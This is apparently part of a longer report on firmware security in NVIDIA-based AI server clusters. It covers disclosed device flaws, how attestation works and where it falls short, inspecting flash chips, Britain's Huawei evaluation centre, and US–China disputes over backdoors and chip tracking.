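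NVIDIA evidently meant the two controllers to be separate, but the separation failed in two successive generations. The published descriptions are too brief to tell whether the same mistake caused both flaws. An intruder who used the BMC flaws in Moore's survey to become a BMC administrator might therefore have been able to go beyond the host and run code on the controller that manages the GPUs.

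Other flaws in GPU boards were less serious. The Emirati notice also describes one in the start-up firmware of Hopper GPUs that let a tenant (a customer who rents part of a shared server) disable a GPU. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a wrong setting in similar firmware that let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debugging access. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302* reports the same error in LS10, a chip that switches traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA listed denial of service as the only possible effect in both cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) covers a flaw in a small controller for the ConnectX-8 adapters on B300 boards, which let an attacker change registers that should have been inaccessible. Its severity score was only 5.9, but NVIDIA listed data tampering among its possible effects.

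NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 lists 98 flaws in its GPU driver, 63 of them high in severity, according to the Japanese news site Security NEXT (*NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*, 2026). Some are in firmware and others in the parts of the driver that run on the host. Because the GSP-RM firmware comes with the driver, an owner can fix its flaws by updating the driver, without writing to the GPU's flash chip.

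#### From a virtual machine into the adapter

The worst disclosed flaws in adapters and DPUs concern shared servers. A ConnectX or BlueField adapter can present itself as several virtual functions, or virtual adapters, and the operator can assign one to each customer's virtual machine. On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed that the adapter failed to check the size of some commands arriving through a virtual function. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) scores the flaw 9.0 and says it would likely let an attacker run code on the device itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes a second flaw in identical words. PT Security's *PT-2026-54608* (2026) confirms that access to a customer's virtual machine or container would be enough to start an attack.

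This could undermine the IOMMU as well. The IOMMU keeps tenants apart using a label on each request that identifies the virtual function it came from, and the adapter supplies that label. An intruder who ran code on the adapter might be able to put another tenant's label on a request, though NVIDIA has not published anything showing that these flaws allowed this.

A third flaw with a score of 9.0 affected Virtio-net, software on BlueField-3 cards that imitates a standard network card for virtual machines. A user with few rights in a virtual machine could send a message that wrote data of their choice to a memory location of their choice. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that NVIDIA found the flaw itself and that nobody had reported an attack. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products*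 (2026) dates the fix to 28 July. Virtio-net runs on the card's Arm cores, in the part the owner controls, so an owner without virtual machines could remove it.

A state that gives a whole cluster to one trusted team is much less exposed to these three flaws than a cloud company, but it still has reason to worry about intruders who start with more access. In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that its adapters' management interface let a local attacker change settings without proper permission. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) scores the flaw at 8.7 on BlueField, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23262* (2025) scores it at 6.3 on ConnectX. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes a flaw from a month later that let someone with high privileges run code on either device. Its score was a moderate 6.7 because the attacker needed those privileges first. An intruder who had taken over a host might well have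 them, and would gain a place to hide that survives reinstalling the operating system.

#### How the fixes reach owners

NVIDIA disclosed that last flaw on 22 October 2025. Dell's advisory to its customers, *DSA-2026-121* (2026), followed more than four months later, on 3 March 2026. It lists corrected firmware for ConnectX adapters but refers owners of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards to NVIDIA for theirs. An owner who relied on Dell for every update would have left the BlueField cards vulnerable.

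Vendors may also disclose flaws long after fixing them. According to NVIDIA's notice of July 2026, the virtual-function flaws do not affect ConnectX firmware from version 46.3008 on. Dell was already offering version 40.46.3048 for the ConnectX-8 in March. If the 40 only identifies the adapter model, as it appears to, that release was already past 46.3008, and NVIDIA had shipped the fix about four months before announcing the flaws. Owners who updated promptly would have been protected during those months. But an intelligence service could have compared the old and new images, found the flaws, and exploited them against owners who saw no reason to update yet.

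## Checking which firmware each device runs

An owner can compare an update file with other customers' copies to confirm that it is the ordinary release, but this doesn't show that any device installed it. The version number a device displays isn't proof either, because an implant can fake it, as iLOBleed did. Owners have two stronger methods. Some devices can issue a signed report on the firmware they loaded, which is called attestation. For devices that can't, a technician can open the server and read its flash chips.

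### How attestation works

Under secure boot, each boot stage checks the next one's signature. An attesting device also hashes each stage before running it, and engineers call that hash a measurement.

A plain list of hashes would be easy to fake, because malicious firmware could send the hashes of the genuine version. Many devices prevent this with a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which ties the device's signing key to the firmware it loaded. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scheme. A typical check has six steps.

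1. At the factory, the maker gives each chip its own secret, which only the chip's fixed start-up code can read.
2. When the device starts, this code hashes the first firmware stage and combines the hash with the secret to make a new secret. It locks the original away until the next restart and passes on only the new one.
3. Each stage does the same for the stage after it.
4. The device derives a signing key from the resulting secret.
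5. The checker, a computer the owner trusts, sends a fresh random number. The device signs its measurements together with this number.
6. The checker verifies the signature and compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash that the maker publishes for the genuine image.

If U is the factory secret, H the hash function and F a function that nobody can run backwards, the secrets are:

S₁ = F(U, H(stage 1))
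S₂ = F(S₁, H(stage 2))

Changing one bit of stage 1 changes S₁ and therefore every later secret and key. A malicious stage 1 cannot compute the genuine S₁, because it would need U. The random number stops an intruder from tampering with the device and then replaying a good report recorded earlier.

The report covers only what the device measures. If the measurements skipped the Linux kernel, as the start-up check on one Supermicro board did, a device with an altered kernel would send a report that showed no change. Firmware is also measured only when it loads, so the hashes stay the same if an intruder later exploits a memory error to run code in a working BMC.

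Devices and checkers exchange these messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard. DMTF released version 1.4.0 in May 2025 (DMTF, *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, 2025), and SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, 2026). DMTF also publishes *libspdm*, working code that supports SPDM over the management bus inside a server and over ordinary networks. A state's engineers could therefore build their own checker, but they would still depend on each device maker's choice of what to measure.

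### Attesting an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the details on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into every GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from its fused secret and the hashes of its firmware, and uses this second key to sign reports. A chain of five certificates connects the second key to a root certificate that NVIDIA issued to itself. The report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the GPU's firmware and driver versions. The checker downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. It also queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

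NVIDIA therefore makes the device, vouches for its identity and sets the values its firmware report should match. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two processors inside the GPU produces the report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents contradict each other.

NVIDIA says the measurements cover the firmware in the GPU's flash chip, the hardware configuration, the state of the chip during start-up and operation, and the firmware that the driver loads. That last item should include GSP-RM, so attestation can show which version the GPU is running, which a hash of the file on the host's disk cannot do. Attestation may also reveal some changes to the GPU's stored settings.

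NVIDIA's "Driver" measurements don't cover the part of the driver that runs on the host. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified kernel driver and still passing the check. A reply explained that the GPU measures only the firmware it receives from the driver. An owner has to verify the kernel driver through the host.

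The user also asked how to calculate the expected measurements independently, but the reply gave no method. A state that had spent months studying one firmware file would want to confirm that its GPUs run exactly that file, without relying on NVIDIA for the hash. It could probably load the file on a test GPU, record the measurements and use them as its own reference values. It would still have to rely on the GPU to measure the firmware correctly.

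#### Running the check offline

In the simplest arrangement, the owner sends each GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed pass or fail result. The service also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. A state that checked its whole cluster this way would give NVIDIA, an American company, a fairly complete inventory of the cluster.

An alternative that NVIDIA calls a local verifier compares the values on the owner's own computer. It still uses NVIDIA's online services for reference values and certificate status, according to the company's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Intel (2026) describes the same dependence in its own attestation product.

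For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores copies of both kinds of data on the owner's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that access requires an agreement with the company. The licence terms, updated in September (NVIDIA, 2026), require payment for commercial use and let NVIDIA or an independent auditor inspect the customer's usage records.

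A state might manage without Trust Outpost by saving the reference values itself. They are ordinary signed files that a checker downloads and can keep, as an example from the internet standards body IETF shows. Two problems would grow with time. The first is that the certificates behind the reference values expire. In Intel's sample report for a Blackwell GPU, they expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificate lasts until the year 9999. The state could reasonably accept an expired certificate on a file it had saved while the certificate was valid. The second problem is that the state would not find out if NVIDIA revoked a certificate because someone had stolen a key.

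The state can therefore check firmware offline, but it must obtain the files beforehand and get new ones for every firmware version it wants to install. Network adapters are easier to check. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that reference values for ConnectX adapters come with the firmware releases.

#### Confidential computing

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the server's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the customer's software runs in an encrypted virtual machine on the host's processor. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and GPUs encrypt the data they send each other. The GPU releases the keys for this encryption only after attestation succeeds.

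A state that owns its servers could use the same feature to protect a training run from the servers' BMCs. The feature is designed to withstand an attacker who controls the host, including its BIOS, and can rewrite the GPU's flash chip through the BMC. It doesn't guarantee that the GPU will keep working, so an attacker could still stop or delay the training run.

Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the protection. With confidential computing on, the host could still read values from 1,042 locations in the GPU's control registers, and NVIDIA has not published what these locations do. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to GSP-RM but left some of their metadata exposed, so an intruder on the host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands.

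Attestation can be hard to separate from confidential computing. One of Intel's tools for collecting GPU reports works only with confidential computing turned on, and changing that setting requires restarting the GPU. A state that runs its training jobs directly on the hosts might have to change how it runs them, or take nodes out of service for each check.

### Two malicious images

Suppose NVIDIA releases a GPU firmware image whose hash begins with 3f9c and publishes that hash as the reference value. A warehouse worker replaces the image on one GPU with an altered copy whose hash begins with a07e. The GPU should refuse to start the copy because NVIDIA's signature no longer matches, but a flaw like those in Supermicro's BMCs could let it through. The GPU would then report a07e and fail the comparison. The altered firmware could not produce a valid signed report of 3f9c, because the GPU derived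 its signing key from a07e.

Suppose someone on NVIDIA's development team hides malicious code in the next release before the company builds the image. Unaware of the code, NVIDIA signs the image and publishes its hash, which begins with 81d2, as the new reference value. Every GPU that installs the release reports that hash and passes the check.

Attestation therefore tells an owner whether a device runs the maker's image. It cannot tell them whether the image is safe.

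Checking a device's firmware hash against the maker's reference value makes it harder to target one customer with a special image. The image would carry a valid signature but have a different hash, so the maker would also need to give that customer a false reference value. A state could catch this by comparing its reference values with those of other customers, just as it can compare update files.

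### An open root of trust

A root of trust that reported false measurements would defeat all of these checks, and its code in NVIDIA's GPUs is closed-source. Caliptra, an open-source design from CHIPS Alliance, is an attempt to fix that. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chip designer builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. Its hardware design, fixed start-up code and firmware are all public. The start-up code checks and measures two firmware programs, and together they handle the chip's identity and sign its reports. The part to inspect is small by chip standards. The complete security subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, roughly 62 percent of them for encryption and key storage. The project also publishes its tests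 and results, and outside firms have reviewed the design. Outsiders cannot examine NVIDIA's own root of trust in any of these ways.

Most of the chip remains closed. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's scope as "deliberately minimalistic". The slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explain that in the fuller version, firmware specific to each chip runs on a separate controller. The chip's maker can keep that firmware secret. Caliptra can measure closed firmware without making it readable. In one of the start-up sequences in the slides, the chip's own root of trust takes measurements and sends them to Caliptra, so their accuracy depends on code outside the open block. A public design also doesn't prove that a factory built the chip to match. Checking that would require destroying sample chips and examining their circuits under a microscope.

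There is little public information about which products contain Caliptra. MacDonald and colleagues say it now ships in production in data-centre chips, but don't name any. Axiado describes building it into its server control chip. Kelly's *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025) lists it as part of the security design of Microsoft's cloud. In *Caliptra* (2022), SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to demand it from suppliers of processors and of network and storage chips. Unlike those companies, a medium-sized state probably doesn't buy enough chips to insist on it.

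None of these accounts mentions an NVIDIA GPU that contains Caliptra, although NVIDIA helped found the project. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start from NVIDIA's own security processor. A state buying a DGX B300 should assume that the GPUs' root of trust is closed unless NVIDIA says otherwise in writing.

Google and AMD engineers have proposed a standard way for owners to install their own identity certificates on a device alongside the maker's, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects SPDM 1.5 to include it. If so, a state could enrol each device once, on delivery, and afterwards recognise it without NVIDIA's certificate servers. It would still need reference values to check the device's firmware against.

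### Devices that cannot attest

NVIDIA supports attestation for the B300 GPU and publishes reference values for the ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3. These make up 18 of the 74 devices counted earlier in one DGX B300. NVIDIA's *SPDM* describes support for the SPDM protocol in the company's switches for GPU traffic. Some newer storage drives also support SPDM, including Micron's 7600, according to insideHPC's *Micron Unveils SSDs for AI* (2025).

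Programmable logic chips and small controllers, such as those in power supplies, often have no protected key for signing reports. The BMC can collect their version numbers, but the owner is then again relying on the BMC to report them accurately.

Makers measure BMC software as one image, so a mismatch shows that something in the image has changed but not which program. Engineers from Microsoft and the company KonaSense have proposed measuring each software package separately. A state that builds its own BMC software from OpenBMC could then change one package and confirm that the others were still the ones it had inspected.

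### Flaws beneath the measurements

The start-up code in a root of trust cannot be changed after the chip is made, so intruders cannot alter it, but nobody can repair a mistake in it either. MacDonald and colleagues warn that flaws in this code or in the circuits can let an attacker extract keys or forge reports on every device already sold. In 2018, researchers published such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch console, and NVIDIA could correct it only in newly made chips. Caliptra's open code has also had flaws, some of which AI tools found in 2026.

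Someone with physical access may be able to steal keys even from hardware that has no such mistake. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's own service still rated as trustworthy. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for comparable equipment. With the stolen keys, they could sign false reports about what an Intel processor was running. Intel told them that an update could not fix the underlying weakness in its current processors.

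The researchers took a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. This worked because the processor that was supposed to confirm the connection was already giving false confirmations. They could then run AI work with no protection and still pass NVIDIA's check.

Intel and AMD do not intend their products to prevent physical attacks like this. This is a serious gap for a cloud customer who cannot see the server. A state is better placed because it controls the building and can list the processors and GPUs it owns. NVIDIA's reports contain an identifier for each GPU, so the state's checker could reject a report from any GPU that does not belong in that node. The list would be less useful if someone had extracted a processor's keys before delivery, in a warehouse or at a repair centre.

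### Reading the flash chips

An inspector can also have the firmware read directly from the flash chip, without relying on what the device reports. A technician powers down the server, connects a reader to the chip, copies its contents and compares them with the official image. Malicious firmware cannot interfere with the copying because it isn't running. The method needs no device key or certificate and works on old hardware.

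It is too slow to use on every node, so inspectors have to sample. If they pick n of N nodes at random, any one altered node escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If k nodes are altered, the probability that all of them escape is about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ

Suppose an intruder has altered ten of the 12,500 nodes in the illustrative cluster and the inspectors examine 300. The probability of missing all ten is (1 − 0.024)¹⁰, or about 78 percent, so the inspectors have about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of altered nodes.

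| Altered nodes | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 11,875 |
| 10 | 22% | about 3,200 |
| 100 | 91% | about 370 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 40 |

If opening a node and reading its chips took two hours, 3,200 inspections would take one person more than three working years. The figures also hold only if the technician reads the right chip, because a copy of the BMC's flash doesn't show which firmware the network adapters run.

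A saboteur may need to alter only a few nodes, because one slow GPU can hold up an entire training job. Inspectors should choose nodes unpredictably and keep the list secret, since an insider who knew it could restore the genuine firmware before the inspection.

Some firmware never appears in a flash chip that a technician can reach. The GPU's first start-up code and fuse settings are inside the GPU chip itself, and the driver loads GSP-RM from the host each time it starts. Code that an intruder runs only in memory disappears when the technician cuts the power. Flash chips also hold settings, accounts and logs that differ between healthy servers, so inspectors cannot simply compare whole chips, and a malicious change to a setting is easy to miss among them. Comparing firmware with the maker's release would also miss an implant in the release itself.

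## What governments and outside auditors have been able to inspect

An inspector has to study the firmware image to find an implant in a maker's official release, and this is far easier with the maker's source code and help. Britain has received more of both from a foreign supplier than any other state is publicly known to have received.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. British telephone companies were using a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know whether that was safe. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and supplied it with source code. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products HCSEC's staff examined.

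From 2014, an Oversight Board reported on the centre every year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to get. The centre produced 30 reports that year, despite the pandemic: 24 on single products, five on an operator's whole installation and one on software quality.

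The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters interfered with the centre. For 2020 they found that six of the centre's nine requests for hardware had arrived late, and that the letter authorising its director to run it had lapsed in December. The Board was satisfied that the late deliveries had not affected the centre's work, and Huawei later renewed the letter. The centre's inspectors still relied on the company they were inspecting for their equipment, budget and legal authority.

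#### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the Board told the government that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In its 2018 report, the Board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage those risks in the long term.

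The inspectors found careless engineering but no backdoor. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the Board's 2018 finding that Huawei did not sufficiently control security-critical software from other companies. According to the Board's 2019 report, for example, the software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A programmer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily have missed the others. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018.

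The law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), says the Board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Li and Soo wrote in the South China Morning Post that the Board had "ruled out" interference, but inspecting code cannot establish that.

Inspection led to repairs. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in the code that handled messages from users in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them all and rewrote some of the code. It also had to replace or update a very large number of circuit boards that ran an old operating system from another supplier. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had dealt with 52 percent of the boards, another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life, and 25 percent remained. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

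### The struggle for binary equivalence

For most of its history, the centre could not be sure that the source code it inspected was the code used in the devices. Huawei supplied source code to Banbury and finished images to the telephone companies. The inspectors had to prove that the images running in devices were built from the source code they had inspected, which is called binary equivalence.

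Inspectors can test an image by building it themselves and comparing the result with the one in use. They need the source code, the same version of the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) and every setting the maker used. Even then, two untampered builds often differ, because the tools may write the date, a folder name or the order in which they processed files into the image. The maker can remove these variations so that every build is identical (a reproducible build), or the inspectors can trace each difference to a harmless cause. They also have to leave the maker's signature out of the comparison, since they can't produce it.

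Comparing a clean build with the signed release can catch an attack that neither source inspection nor attestation would reveal. In the SolarWinds case, the intruders added their code during the build, so inspectors could have read the stored source code and found nothing wrong. A clean build from the same source would not have matched the signed release.

The test can miss code inserted by a malicious compiler, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. This code appears nowhere in the source. If the maker supplies inspectors with such a compiler, their build will contain the same hidden code and the two images will match. Inspectors can reduce this risk by obtaining the compiler independently.

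The NCSC wanted the centre to demonstrate equivalence routinely for all Huawei products in British networks. When Huawei tried to provide it, the work exposed wider faults in the company's build process. In 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, the Board wrote that it could not be confident that the centre had examined the code running on British networks.

In 2020 Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds. It also promised equivalence for the official releases of all network products it sold to British operators from December 2020. The 2021 report seems to be the last the government published, so there is no public record of whether Huawei kept the promise.

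### Would this work for AI servers?

Huawei accepted the arrangement because it needed Britain, an important and highly visible customer, and the government made the centre's work a condition of keeping Huawei equipment in the networks. A state that wants a few thousand NVIDIA servers has much less bargaining power, because NVIDIA can sell them to someone else. The state might have more bargaining power as part of a group of buyers, or with a smaller supplier, such as a server maker that wants a large contract.

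The number of suppliers is another difficulty. Even if NVIDIA agreed to open its source code, Broadcom, Delta and Micron would each have to decide whether to open theirs for the DGX B300's switches, power supplies and drives.

The workload is less discouraging. The British centre completed 24 product evaluations in a year with 39 people, so a centre of that size might manage a first review of one server model in about a year. The comparison is loose because a power supply's firmware is far smaller than a telephone exchange's, while GSP-RM, the driver program inside the GPU, may be harder to review than either. New releases would also keep adding to the work.

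A third country can also disrupt an inspection. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, including its British business, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which reduced the productivity of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company on 1 November 2020 to keep it running. By then the United States had also restricted the foreign-made chips that Huawei could use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some of Huawei's products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July 2020 the government announced that operators had to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

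When a state imports American servers, the country that supplies them also controls exports. The US government might require NVIDIA to get a licence before sharing firmware source code with a foreign government, and might refuse to grant one.

Some American companies have shown source code to governments on narrower terms. Microsoft has run a programme for this since 2003, and in 2015 IBM let Chinese officials read some of its code in a controlled room. Such access can help an inspector find flaws, but the inspector learns little about the customer's own machines without also being able to build the code and compare the result with what is installed on them.

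### China's complaint about Intel

China has raised two public complaints about American hardware that directly concern AI servers. On 16 October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a security review of Intel's products. The association is an industry group with close ties to the state but no power to ban anything.

Part of the association's complaint concerned the BMC. It pointed out that Intel had helped create IPMI and that a BMC lets someone start a computer and reinstall its operating system remotely. It cited a published flaw in Intel's BMC software and criticised Intel for including a web server program from 2014 in firmware released for a server board in December 2022. It separately alleged that the Management Engine, a small computer inside Intel's processors, amounted to a backdoor.

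Intel replied the next day that it followed the law wherever it operated and put product safety and quality first. It said it would talk to the authorities to clarify the matter.

Much of the association's technical description was accurate. BMCs do give remote control, and Intel, like many other companies, shipped old code with known flaws. But the association inferred bad intent from features that Intel had documented and mistakes that researchers had already made public. Its complaint would apply almost as well to Chinese BMC software, since Moore's survey found serious flaws in products from Huawei and H3C.

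### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The more serious complaint came from a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a GPU the company had designed for sale in China within US export limits. About two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had announced that the US government would let it resume sales of the chip.

The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It added that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had said NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

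The claim about experts may derive from a January 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposed building export controls into chips and argued that products on sale already had much of the necessary functionality. It was referring to features such as secure boot and attestation, which a government could adapt for the purpose, not to a hidden switch discovered in an NVIDIA GPU.

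The same day, NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 10 August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster repeated that the H20 was unsafe and could contain a remote shutdown function. NVIDIA denied this too. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and that month NVIDIA reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it.

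Trade policy then became more important than the technical question. The US government later allowed sales of a stronger GPU, the H200, under licences granted case by case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 NVIDIA had stopped selling H200s under those licences and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. The company had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Meanwhile, China has promoted its own replacements.

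No public technical evidence has settled whether the H20 contains a backdoor. The Chinese regulator has not published a test or any documents it received, and NVIDIA has not published the chip's firmware source code. China has skilled researchers and plenty of H20s to examine, and the regulator would have had a strong reason to publicise a working backdoor. Its silence is some evidence against the accusation, but not conclusive, because an intelligence service that found a backdoor might keep it secret.

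The two sides may also have meant different things by remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied that the chips contain a function for it, which could be true even though NVIDIA can sign a new firmware image that disables a GPU. To rule out a hidden function, NVIDIA would have to provide the source code for all of the GPU's firmware, including the fixed start-up code, show that it matches the code on the devices, and disclose the circuit design. No chip company is known to have given a foreign government that much access.

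### American proposals to locate exported chips

The lawmakers' proposals that the Chinese regulator mentioned were real. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters about plans for a bill that would verify the location of exported AI chips and stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. Stopping a chip from starting up is a form of remote disablement. Foster said the technology for tracking was already available.

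The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced that month, focused on the location of chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspection, and would have to show whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden country.

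Commerce would choose among the methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the GPUs. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that inspections at regular intervals would give a smuggler time to prepare the building before the inspectors came.

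The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on chip limits (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last that the Chip Security Act and two related bills needed to join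 the package. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

#### NVIDIA's own location software

NVIDIA has introduced its own monitoring without waiting for the law. In December 2025 it presented its data-centre monitoring software as optional for customers and said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that cloud companies in that region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a wider compliance programme that requires neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence.

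NVIDIA says it will use its Fleet Intelligence tool "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA did not say when the new tracking requirement would start.

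Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from latency, the time a message takes to travel. A reference computer at a known place sends the server a fresh challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

d = 200 × (t − p) / 2

where d is in kilometres, t is the total time in milliseconds and p is the shortest time the server needs to prepare its reply. If t − p is one millisecond, the server is at most 100 kilometres away. Congestion or an indirect cable can make it seem farther away than it is, but an owner can't make the signal travel faster. The check needs a reply that only the right GPU could have signed. Otherwise a smuggler could leave another computer at the approved address to answer for it.

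Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance adds roughly a third of a millisecond to the round trip. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same city.

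#### Why buyers see remote control

A location check reads information from a server and doesn't need the ability to stop it, but foreign buyers have understandable reasons to associate location checks with remote shutdown. The check requires regular contact with a company under US law, and the company can learn which GPUs an owner has and whether they are running. If a GPU fails the check, someone will want to act, and Foster's original plan was to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. The bill also allows mechanisms in firmware, which the owner usually can't read or replace.

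Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, including some from Dell and Supermicro, to catch smuggling to China. In some cases the trackers were inside the servers themselves. They were separate devices, not features of the GPU, but a buyer who found one would have good reason to ask what else was in the machine.

NVIDIA's requirement applies to neoclouds, so a state that runs its own cluster may not have to install Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act would reach further, because it covers exported chips regardless of who owns them. If Commerce required location signals, a state could not keep its cluster fully isolated. If it required inspections instead, the state would have to admit auditors to a building it may want to keep secret. Beijing objected to all of the bills in July, when lawmakers moved to add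 them to the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

On 5 August 2025, five days after the Chinese summons, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company post that NVIDIA's GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them.

The main argument is that criminals and hostile states could also use a built-in switch if they learned how to operate it. Reber cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that kept a copy of each key for the government. Researchers found flaws in it that users could exploit, and the project failed. Reber also rejected a comparison with the functions that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those functions and controls them, but would not control a switch fixed in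 a chip.

The security argument is sound. One stolen key could disable GPUs in many countries at once, and NVIDIA lost signing material in the LAPSUS$ break-in. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to make the argument, since it was trying to persuade China to buy the H20.

In the post, Reber argued against a permanent switch in the hardware, but NVIDIA can change a GPU's behaviour through signed firmware without one. He also defended monitoring software by saying that customers could choose whether to use it. Neoclouds outside the United States no longer have that choice if they want to remain NVIDIA customers. This condition of business does not prove that NVIDIA has added anything to the chips.

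### Independent reviews of closed firmware

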